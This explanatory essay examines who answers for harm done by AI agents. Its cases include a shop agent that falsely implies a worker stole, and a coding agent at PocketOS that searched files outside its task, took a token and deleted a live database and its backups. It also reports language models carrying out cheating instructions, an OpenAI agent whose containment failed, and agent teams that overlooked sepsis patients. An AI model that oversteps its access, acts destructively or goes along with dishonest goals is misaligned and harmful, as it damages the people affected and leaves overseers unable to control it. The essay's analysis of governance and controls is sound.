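Dana, who packs orders in the warehouse, applies for a better job elsewhere. The other company asks the shop to confirm her dates of employment and adds, "Is there anything else we should know?" The agent finds a February email about stock that went missing on Dana's shifts and replies that the shop investigated her for theft. It did, but a manager cleared her a week later and told her in person, so the mailboxes contain no record that she was cleared. The other company withdraws its offer. Nobody at the shop sees the agent's reply until Dana asks what went wrong.

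In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias gives the best-known argument that nobody is to blame for such a harm. The argument has three premises.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. Nobody has that control over what a learning machine does in a particular case, because its makers don't fix its behaviour in advance and its operators can't predict it.
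3. The machine can't bear responsibility itself.
4. So when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Matthias says that with ordinary objects, the instructions divide responsibility between maker and user. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. A machine that learns has no fixed list of normal behaviour. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and Matthias thinks it can't justly be held responsible.

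Matthias was most concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. The model behind the shop's agent probably doesn't learn in use, since its training ended before the shop bought the product. But the director still couldn't have predicted the reply about Dana, because it depended on how a stranger worded a question and on which of several thousand emails a search returned.

Matthias's argument requires too much foresight for blame. He dismisses the idea of predicting errors statistically, because knowing that 97% of lifts run well doesn't rule out a particular failure. But we often blame people for harms they could foresee only in general. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child will step into the road. The director didn't know that the agent would write about Dana, but she could easily have known that an agent with access to every mailbox might repeat something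 private or out of date.

### Four responsibility gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four problems and argue that Matthias described only one of them.

| Gap | What is missing | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Depends on what the director knew, or should have known, about the agent's access |
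| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain what happened and why | The HR assistant can't say why the agent mentioned February |
| Public accountability | A public official who must justify a decision to citizens | Does not arise, because the shop is private, but would if a city council used the agent |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | The director was thinking about saving time, and the assistant assumed the vendor had chosen safe settings |

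An employer can close one of these gaps and leave another open. A good audit log might let the HR assistant explain the reply within an hour, even if nobody deserves blame for it. Or the director might clearly deserve blame while nobody can explain why the model produced that sentence.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry most about the long-term effects of culpability gaps. If the people who design and run a system can always excuse themselves, they have less reason to be careful. Victims still want somebody to be angry with, and may settle on a scapegoat.

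### The employer took the risk

Nobody chose the reply about Dana, but the director made it possible by opening every mailbox to an agent that needed only names, job titles and dates. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that whenever a system seems to decide something, people have chosen its objectives, its limits and the actions open to it. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

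The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) gives a version of his example, in which a hospital's managers must divide money between treatments. They would be responsible if they divided it themselves, so it is hard to see why they should escape responsibility by asking a machine to do it.

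This reply works well against the director, but less well against a more careful one who limits the agent to the staff list, tests it on 500 old requests and tells it to confirm dates only. She knows that a small chance of error remains, as does anyone who hires a human assistant. If the agent then invents a dismissal, she hasn't done wrong, because she took proper care and accepted a small risk for a good reason. There can therefore still be a responsibility gap, but only where the employer took that care.

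The reply also leaves open whether luck should affect blame. The director of another shop may have been just as careless and given its agent the same access, but the agent never received an awkward question and nobody lost a job. People have long disagreed about whether someone like the director of Dana's shop deserves more blame because her carelessness did harm. The same disagreement would arise over two careless drivers if only one of them hit someone.

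### Taking responsibility without being at fault

People sometimes answer for harm they weren't to blame for. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of him if he felt no differently from a bystander, and we would understand if he wanted to do something for the family.

In the same spirit, the careful director could write to the other company that day, say that the message was false and ask it to reconsider. She could also apologise to Dana. Doing this wouldn't mean that she had done wrong, and it would give Dana most of the help she can use. A prompt correction might get Dana the job back, which blaming someone wouldn't do.

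But Dana can't rely on the director's goodwill, and a director who fears a lawsuit may say nothing. An employer can also fake this kind of responsibility by telling the HR assistant to sign the apology. The director can take responsibility for an organisation she runs, but nobody takes responsibility when she assigns it to a junior colleague.

### An old problem in large organisations

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that culpability gaps existed long before machine learning. Companies and government departments make decisions through so many people that it may be unfair to blame any one of them, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. If AI agents don't create a new kind of gap, employers need better management rather than a new moral theory.

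Before the shop had an agent, a clerk would have answered the request about Dana. She too would have depended on other people, such as the manager who never wrote down that Dana was cleared. But she might well have paused before typing "theft" about a colleague, and Dana could have asked her afterwards what she was thinking. When the agent answers, no clerk is there to hesitate or explain. But the shop can check a log to see exactly which email the agent found, whereas a clerk might not remember the reply. Whether the gap is wider than before therefore depends a good deal on what the shop records and whether anybody reads it.

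In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, there is no gap if we can trace the harm to a person, because that person is responsible. There is also no gap if we can't and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, because then we were wrong to demand a culprit.

Tigard is right that harm doesn't always have a culprit, as when a storm blows down a fence. But unlike a storm, an agent is something an employer chooses to use, for example to save its HR assistant some typing. Tigard's argument is about who deserves blame. Even if nobody did, the shop would still owe Dana an explanation and a correction.

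### Harms nobody should answer for

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option involves some wrong, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People cope by pretending there is no real conflict, by passing the choice to somebody else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Passing the choice to another person only moves the distress to them. Present-day machines feel no distress, so giving them the choice can spare everyone from it, provided we don't then look for a person to blame.

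Danaher limits this to tragic choices and to systems we have good reason to trust. Dana's case wasn't a tragic choice, because the shop had no conflicting obligations and only had to confirm her dates. A better example is a shop that must dismiss one of two equally good packers, both with children. On Danaher's view, the manager might reasonably leave that choice to an agent, and nobody should condemn her for the result.

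Leaving the choice to an agent has two difficulties. If the packers really are equal, the manager could draw lots, which would be cheaper, and nobody would mistake the result for a judgement of merit. Danaher accepts that lotteries are often suitable, but thinks machines are more useful when there are many considerations to weigh. The manager's discomfort is also useful because it gives her a reason to look for something better, such as shorter hours for both, and she may not look as hard if an agent will choose for her.

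Danaher also considers the objection that employers will use his argument to avoid blame for their decisions by handing them to software. He replies that an organisation should establish openly that a choice is tragic before delegating it. An employer with something to hide is unlikely to hold that discussion, so the safeguard depends on whether someone can insist on it.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller defend acceptable gaps on different grounds. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this as long as the engineers took all reasonable precautions. The same could hold for AI if its makers and users keep the risk as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled which precautions are reasonable for AI. That objection is fair in hard cases, but Dana's isn't one, because the director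 could have closed the mailboxes without making the agent any worse at its job.

### Why the agent can't answer for itself

*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a computer could make such decisions if a person remained accountable for them. But if a computer can't be held accountable, it can't replace that person.

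In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that we trust people with authority partly because misusing it can damage their future. A clerk who considers writing "theft" knows she could lose her job over it, so she has a reason to hold back before she types. The shop can rewrite its agent's instructions, restrict its access or shut it down, but the agent, like Luna, has no career or reputation to protect, so the prospect of these measures doesn't restrain it beforehand. The people and institutions around the agent bear the consequences of its actions, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls the accountability asymmetry.

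An agent may be able to predict that its message will cause Dana to lose a job. DeBardeleben distinguishes predicting a consequence from bearing it. The prediction helps only if the agent's training or instructions lead it to avoid the outcome. Good training may well do that, and could make an agent more discreet than many clerks, but accountability concerns what happens when the training fails.

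DeBardeleben doubts that giving agents something to lose would make them safer, since an agent that wanted to keep its position would have a reason to hide its mistakes or resist being switched off. A practical objection to DeBardeleben's argument is that we already hold companies responsible for autopilots, rather than the autopilots themselves. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but adds that a company's liability applies only after the harm. It prevents harm only if it has already led the company to limit what the agent can do. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes about agents that run scientific computing, but the argument applies to any agent with no stake in the outcome, including one that writes references.

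Some philosophers think a machine can be responsible. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) defends that view, and *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) mentions Christian List's comparison of AI systems with organisations, which can be responsible as groups. Even if they are right, Dana would gain little, because the agent, unlike a company, has no money to pay her.

Medsker and Virmani describe an "accountability vacuum", in which AI systems can cause serious effects faster than anyone can assign responsibility or repair the harm. They give three causes: no single actor controls the whole chain of events, the system acts too quickly for people to intervene, and existing law and ethics assume human decisions made one after another. They also blame the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers since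 Kant have used it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. A company that explains a failure by its agent's autonomy treats a system that merely runs without prompts as if it could govern itself morally.

That criticism is more convincing than their statement that such a failure is "everyone's and no one's". They also say that inspection always uncovers the people who set the permissions and approved the deployment. If so, the failure belongs to those people, and the difficulty is finding them and proving what they knew.

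In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, according to DeBardeleben, an agent took about 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each step. But OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced ways of breaking into systems, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability.

### The moral crumple zone

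If the agent can't answer for the message about Dana, people will look for someone who can, and the HR assistant is the easiest to find because her name is on the agent's settings page. But she didn't know the agent searched mailboxes, and she couldn't change which ones it searched.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. This misled the operators, but early accounts concentrated on their error.

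A person in a moral crumple zone may have done something wrong. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone. They also found that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and that its software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame, but it is hard to believe that she deserved all the criminal blame.

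One can distinguish fair blame from a moral crumple zone by comparing what a person is blamed for with what she controlled. The HR assistant would deserve blame if she had seen the agent send gossip in other replies and told nobody. She wouldn't deserve it merely because the shop had asked her to watch the agent, especially since reviewers in experiments often approve harmful actions.

### Workers who explain decisions they didn't make

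For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used in their jobs. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where software directed or recommended work. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half and included a demonstration of the system. Most of these systems were not AI agents. They included software that flags anomalies in medical scans, approves loans or sets shifts.

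The researchers found that workers' needs depended on how their employer had divided authority and accountability. Doctors could reject the software's suggestion, so it was reasonable to expect them to answer for the diagnosis. Bank staff no longer decided whether to approve a loan, but they still had to tell customers the software's decision and answer for it. One banker said of customers who had been refused, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

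Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All the officer could say was, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Others had seen the software refuse customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, and had little or no way to add that information.

In the third group, employees could formally disagree with the software, but doing so had a drawback. A recruiting director said that people usually followed its recommendation and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team.

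Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) adds that the researchers didn't interview the managers who bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions, and that each role largely coincides with one industry, so the effect of the role is hard to separate from that of banking. The bankers also describe having to explain and apologise, which is milder than taking the blame in Elish's sense. But one can lead to the other, because a customer who hears "I don't know" from the only person she can talk to may well complain about that person.

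The same article reports similar findings from a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić described in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026. Employees who had to explain an AI's decisions often came under pressure to go along with them once they had stopped learning anything from their listeners.

### Agents on the organisation chart

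Some employers give their agents names and job titles, which can shift blame away from people altogether. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,261 managers and executives in HR and finance. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, 31% said their company described AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said it listed AI agents on organisation or work charts.

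The researchers then ran an experiment in which each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. All the managers got the same documents, but the researchers told some that the work was by an AI tool, others that it was by an AI employee called Alex-3, and the rest that it was by a human employee called Alex. They obtained 813 usable responses.

Across the whole sample, labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no statistically significant difference. But in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Dunham (2026) reports that managers whose companies already listed agents on their organization charts found about 16% fewer errors when they believed the work came from an AI employee rather than an AI tool. With the employee label, these managers were also more likely to ask somebody else to check the work, and Krass says they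 shifted accountability from themselves towards the AI.

Wiles explains this with a spreadsheet. If you make a mistake in one, you think you made it, but if you call the spreadsheet Steve, you may come to think Steve did. One manager told the researchers that when their company's agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

The result is plausible but tentative. If 23% of the 813 responses came from companies with agents on their org charts, that is about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. An effect found only in one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one found throughout the sample. The researchers also couldn't assign managers to companies at random, so managers at companies that put agents on their org charts might respond differently to the label because of something else about those companies. Still, an employer loses nothing by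 calling its agent a tool, and Krass reports that the employee label didn't increase the use of AI in the experiment.

### Vague instructions and dishonesty

Managers can also avoid blame by not saying exactly what they want. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), which covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw a die roll and reported the result. Higher reports earned more money, so people could gain by lying.

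About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the result of a die roll themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to write rules for which number a machine should report for each roll. Other participants only set a goal for the machine, by choosing a point between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and between 12% and 16% of them chose honesty.

The rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" is plainly an instruction to lie. Choosing "profit" has the same effect, but lets a person avoid spelling out the lie. Part of the difference may come from the design, since a setting labelled "profit" more or less invites people to use it. The sums were also small and only the researchers lost money, so a manager might hesitate more to deceive a real employee or customer.

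In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. Most human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, even though cheating would have earned them more. The models usually complied. Forbidding the specific form of cheating reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

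These results matter for the responsibility gap because the argument for the gap excuses people who couldn't foresee what a machine would do, and some of those people could have foreseen it but preferred not to. Suppose the kitchenware shop's sales manager tells an agent to "get returns down by a third, whatever it takes", and it starts telling customers that their guarantees have expired. She is to blame, even though she can truthfully say she never asked for that, because a sensible person would have wondered how the agent would do it.

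### Who should own the agent

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is held responsible if it does something wrong. Many experts agree. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement, "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 respondents (21 people) agreed. Five disagreed and three were neutral. Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, said that the phrase "autonomous decision maker" allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, described the typical failure as, "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged."

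Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents as decision makers may be fine when little is at stake. The panel's answers are opinions about a loosely worded sentence, so they don't show which forms of governance fail.

The article presenting the panel recommends naming "a human accountable for every decision" and governing the whole system, including the developer and the company that deploys the agent. SmarterArticles points out that these recommendations conflict in practice. Naming someone on a form is much easier than explaining who controlled what, and a court or a newspaper will look at the name first.

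Longer chains of software make it harder to decide who is to blame. SmarterArticles mentions a paper in the journal *Digital Society* that describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's work. If one agent at the shop reads incoming requests, another searches the mail and a third writes the replies, each may have a different owner. All three owners can say that their part worked, since the search found a real email and the reply reported it accurately.

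But people can share responsibility without each having less of it. Each of the three owners can be fully to blame for the message if that owner could easily have prevented it and had good reason to. The shop also needs someone responsible for how the parts work together, and in Dana's case that was the operations director.

An employer can therefore name an owner without creating a moral crumple zone, but only if the owner has enough power. The owner should be able to see what the agent does, change its permissions, stop it without asking anyone, and refuse the job if she isn't given these powers. The HR assistant could still be Dana's contact, because receiving a complaint requires much less control than answering for its cause. If the shop also wants her to answer for the agent, it first has to let her close the mailboxes.

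## How can an employer limit and record what an agent does?

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup whose software runs car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The agent had been given written safety rules, but it could also reach a credential that allowed the deletion. To prevent such harm, an employer has to restrict what an agent's accounts and tools can do. The employer also needs ways to stop the agent, reverse its actions and find out what happened, because no limits will prevent every mistake.

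### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, made by the company whose support bot had invented a login policy a year earlier, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Botcrawl, the agent ran into a credential problem and searched files unrelated to the task. It found an API token, which works like a password for software, and used it to send the hosting company Railway a command to delete a storage volume that held live customer data.

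Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident in a post on X, under the handle lifeof_jer, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In a copy of the post on Readwise, Crane says PocketOS created the token for routine work on web domains and would never have stored it had it known the token could also delete production data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation before deleting the data. It also kept the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

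The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The rental businesses depended on PocketOS for their reservations, payments and vehicle records, and until the data was restored, bookings had to be reconstructed from Stripe payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab reports on Railway's blog that the company eventually recovered the database.

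The safety rules were only instructions, but the token gave the agent permission to act, because Railway's system carried out any valid command that came with it. Cursor's maker and PocketOS could both write instructions for the agent. PocketOS also chose to keep the token where the agent could read it. Railway decided what a token could do and whether a deletion was final.

Crane blames failures at two vendors, but Goudet Alvim (2026) argues in *Bad Vibes* that he is shifting blame for his own decisions. PocketOS did choose where to keep its passwords and backups, and Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". But by Crane's account, Railway offered no way to restrict a token to the test environment, so PocketOS could have hidden the token but not limited what it could be used for.

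Goudet Alvim also objects, rightly, to the word "confessed". When Crane's company asked the agent to explain itself, the agent listed the rules it had broken. As with Luna, the agent's account is much weaker evidence than the command it sent.

Other companies and users have reported similar losses. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is about an agent with access to a production server. These incidents don't show how common such losses are.

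### Access and spending limits

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The agent's authority should normally expire and should never exceed that of the person who authorises it. IMDA also prefers limits that the system enforces to limits written in a prompt. A token that could only edit domains would have protected PocketOS's database even if the model had followed none of its rules.

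Least access requires somebody to work out what each task needs, and it will sometimes prevent the agent from doing something useful. Stability Solutions, the company in one of IMDA's case studies, gives its 26 internal agents as much company information as possible so that they can coordinate teams, for example by warning engineers that a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. Its customer-facing agent gets only a selected set of data, and employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. That protects the company against strangers, but an internal agent with wide access could still repeat an old accusation about a colleague, as the kitchenware shop's agent did about Dana.

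By default, the drug company MSD confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own platform. A coding agent under a similar rule couldn't send commands to a hosting company, but programmers would have to do more of that work themselves.

Spending and volume limits reduce the damage from an action the agent is allowed to take. If a fault makes the kitchenware shop's agent refund £90 on each of 1,000 old orders overnight, the shop loses £90,000. If the payment account accepts no more than £1,500 of refunds a day from the agent, the refunds stop after 16 and the shop loses £1,440. But if a batch of 60 kettles leaks, the same limit leaves 44 customers with valid claims waiting for a person to handle them or for a later day.

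An employer can also set limits for each job. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Special hardware checks every action against these limits, and the agent never receives anyone's salary or bank details. These limits are a strong defence against a payment ten times too large, but they would not necessarily catch a £200 underpayment to one employee, because the total would still be below the maximum.

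### Confirmation, delay and undo

Crane complained that Railway did not even require anyone to type "DELETE". That step would have slowed down a careless person, but an agent can type the word too. A confirmation step protects against an agent only if the request goes to a person through a channel the agent can't use.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments, which are most of what a support agent does. An employer that followed this literally would need a person to approve every message, but people who approve many requests in a row tend to stop reading them. Employers therefore have to decide which messages and payments are serious enough to need approval. IMDA adds that the system should refuse an action when the approver can't be reached, which is safer but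 makes some customers wait until an approver is available.

Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

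This is a sensible way to ration people's attention, but it depends on correctly judging which actions someone can undo. Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the fully automated group because it considers them reversible. An administrator can withdraw access in a minute, but if the agent gave it to the wrong person, that person may already have read the files. An employer should ask whether it can reverse the effect on people as well as the change in the system.

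Delay gives people time to notice a mistake. When the agent deleted PocketOS's volume, customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but a deletion sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions sent by software. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway is also reassessing how finely customers can restrict their tokens.

How much trouble a delay causes depends on the action. Keeping deleted files for two days causes little, though a customer who asked a company to erase her data might object if it kept the data much longer. Holding refunds for two days would annoy the customers who are owed them. A ten-minute hold on email might be enough to catch a fault that affects hundreds of messages, but only if a person or a program is checking for one. Backups let a company recover deleted files if it stores the backups where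 the agent's credentials don't work.

### Owners, identifiers and logs

Each agent needs a named owner who can stop it. Elsayed and Jones surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. Automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy were rated critical or highly critical to trusting it by 80.2% of them, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. One practitioner the researchers interviewed was still asking, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" The percentages show what executives want, but not whether these controls work.

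To stop an agent, its owner has to close the program, cancel the agent's credentials because another program may still be able to use them, and find out which jobs were left half done. For example, a customer may have received her refund but not the email explaining it. Employees then have to finish the work by hand, which IMDA warns is harder if agents have taken over the tasks on which staff used to learn.

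IMDA advises tying an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. If an employer chooses a department or a supervising agent, it should also record a person's name. A supervising agent can pause another agent but can't be held accountable for it, and a department can't be reached outside working hours unless someone in it is on duty.

An agent identifier is a unique credential that lets other systems recognise the agent. It should also show whether the agent is acting for a particular person. Railway's system had no such information. Abdelwahab writes that it responded to the agent as it would have to an ordinary automated script, because the agent presented a valid token. With an identifier, a hosting company could have allowed the script to delete storage and refused the agent.

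Identifiers only help if the employer keeps track of them. Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that a company should begin by cataloguing its agents, their owners and where they run. They also wanted a card for each agent listing its tools and level of autonomy, and a map of how the agents depend on each other. This is a lot of clerical work for a company with thousands of agents, and the catalogue will miss any that employees have set up without telling anyone.

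An audit log makes it possible to explain and correct a harmful action, though it does not prevent one by itself. It should record the agent's commands, any approvals, the agent's identifier and the permissions in force at the time. The log should be stored where the agent can't change it. IMDA also suggests automatic alerts, for instance when an agent attempts something unauthorised or repeats a command too often, because nobody can read everything a busy agent produces.

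Full logs also let managers watch their staff. IMDA wants companies to ensure that records of failures can't be deleted, while European data protection law bars them from keeping personal data longer than necessary. The kitchenware shop could satisfy both by locking its refund log against changes for a fixed period, perhaps until customers can no longer easily dispute a refund, and then erasing it.

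### A route for complaints

Customers also need to be able to reach someone, because none of these controls helps them otherwise. IMDA recommends telling users that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, and which person to contact if it malfunctions or they dislike its decision. This mostly takes staff time, and it is worthwhile because complaints also reveal errors that didn't trigger an alert.

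IMDA's advice here is less satisfactory than its advice on permissions. IMDA places complaints under users' responsibility and suggests a company might ask users to double-check everything the agent tells them. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of an airline's website against another. Such a warning is reasonable for an employee who uses an agent to draft reports, but a customer often has nothing to check the answer against.

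People who never use the agent also need a way to complain about what it does. Dana did not write to the shop's agent about her reference, and the drivers who had booked cars through PocketOS's customers had probably never heard of Cursor. Whoever receives their complaints should be able to correct a record, refund money and contact anyone who received false information.

### How the frameworks differ

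Many of these ideas appeared in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2023. They proposed seven practices: checking that an agent suits the task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them, setting cautious defaults, making its activity easy to understand, monitoring it automatically, making it traceable to somebody, and keeping the ability to switch it off. They presented these as a starting point and listed many unanswered questions about each.

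Singapore's framework turns similar ideas into a plan for organisations. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. It covers risk assessment, human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities. Its main advantage is that it assigns tasks to specific groups. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams try to break them, and users report problems.

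In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues address the narrower problem of how an outside service can tell whom an agent acts for and what it may do. They propose extending the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the person has delegated a task to the agent within stated limits. The service checks all three before it acts. At PocketOS, the third token might have recorded a limit of "domains only", but this would have protected the database only if Railway's system had been built to read and enforce that limit.

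*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, compares the systems agents need to the shared systems that make the internet usable. Some would link an agent's actions to a person or company, some would shape how agents deal with each other, and some would detect and reverse harm through incident reports and rollbacks. A single shop can limit its own agent, but it can't build much of this, because it can't make a bank, a courier and a hotel all accept the same procedure for undoing an agent's mistake.

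Such systems would need shared technical standards, because a delegation token is useless to a company if its suppliers' systems can't read it. NIST, the US standards agency, is working on these standards. In February 2026 it announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations could apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents.

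Even a perfect token would not settle who is legally responsible for an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. The paper proposes a register that links each agent to an identified person or company. This would help most when a business receives an order from an unknown company's agent, and less for a customer of the kitchenware shop, who already knows which company to complain to.

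### Limits for the refund agent

For the shop's support agent, the controls might look like this.

| Action | Limit | Who approves | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Requires an order number and returns one customer's record | Nobody | The message that prompted the search and the record it returned |
| Refund up to £100 | Original card only, once per order, £1,500 a day in total | Nobody | Amount, order, reason and the agent's identifier |
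| Refund over £100, or any refund where two customers match | The agent can prepare the payment but not send it | Support worker | What she saw, her decision and her reason |
| Email a customer | Only to the address on the order, after a ten-minute hold | Nobody, unless a check flags the text | The full text and any change to it |
| Delete an account | No access | A manager, who does it herself | Her login and the customer's request |

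Most of this is easy to set up if the shop's payment and support software offers the settings. But requiring an order number means that a customer who has lost her confirmation email will need help from a person.

The limits in the table would still allow several harms. The agent could wrongly refuse a £90 refund, because nearly every limit is there to stop it from doing too much. It could send a false statement about a guarantee to the right address. It could make 15 bad refunds every day without reaching the daily maximum. It might also treat customers who write in poor English less generously, which nobody would see in a single case. To find such errors, the shop would have to inspect a random sample of cases, including refusals, and compare how the agent treats different customers.

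### When several agents share the work

Employers increasingly divide a job among several agents. This can make permissions easier to limit, since the agent that reads messages needn't be able to make payments, but it can also leave nobody checking the whole result. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 12 tasks and found that they behaved less ethically than single models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

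In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

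The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of nine agents, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They repeated most set-ups about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 patients with sepsis than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two.

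A more capable model did not always do worse in a team. In a second task, which was to build a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. An employer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent or from the same team's results on another job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for when people fail to help in an emergency because others could. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. They often kept to their own part of the code, as instructed.

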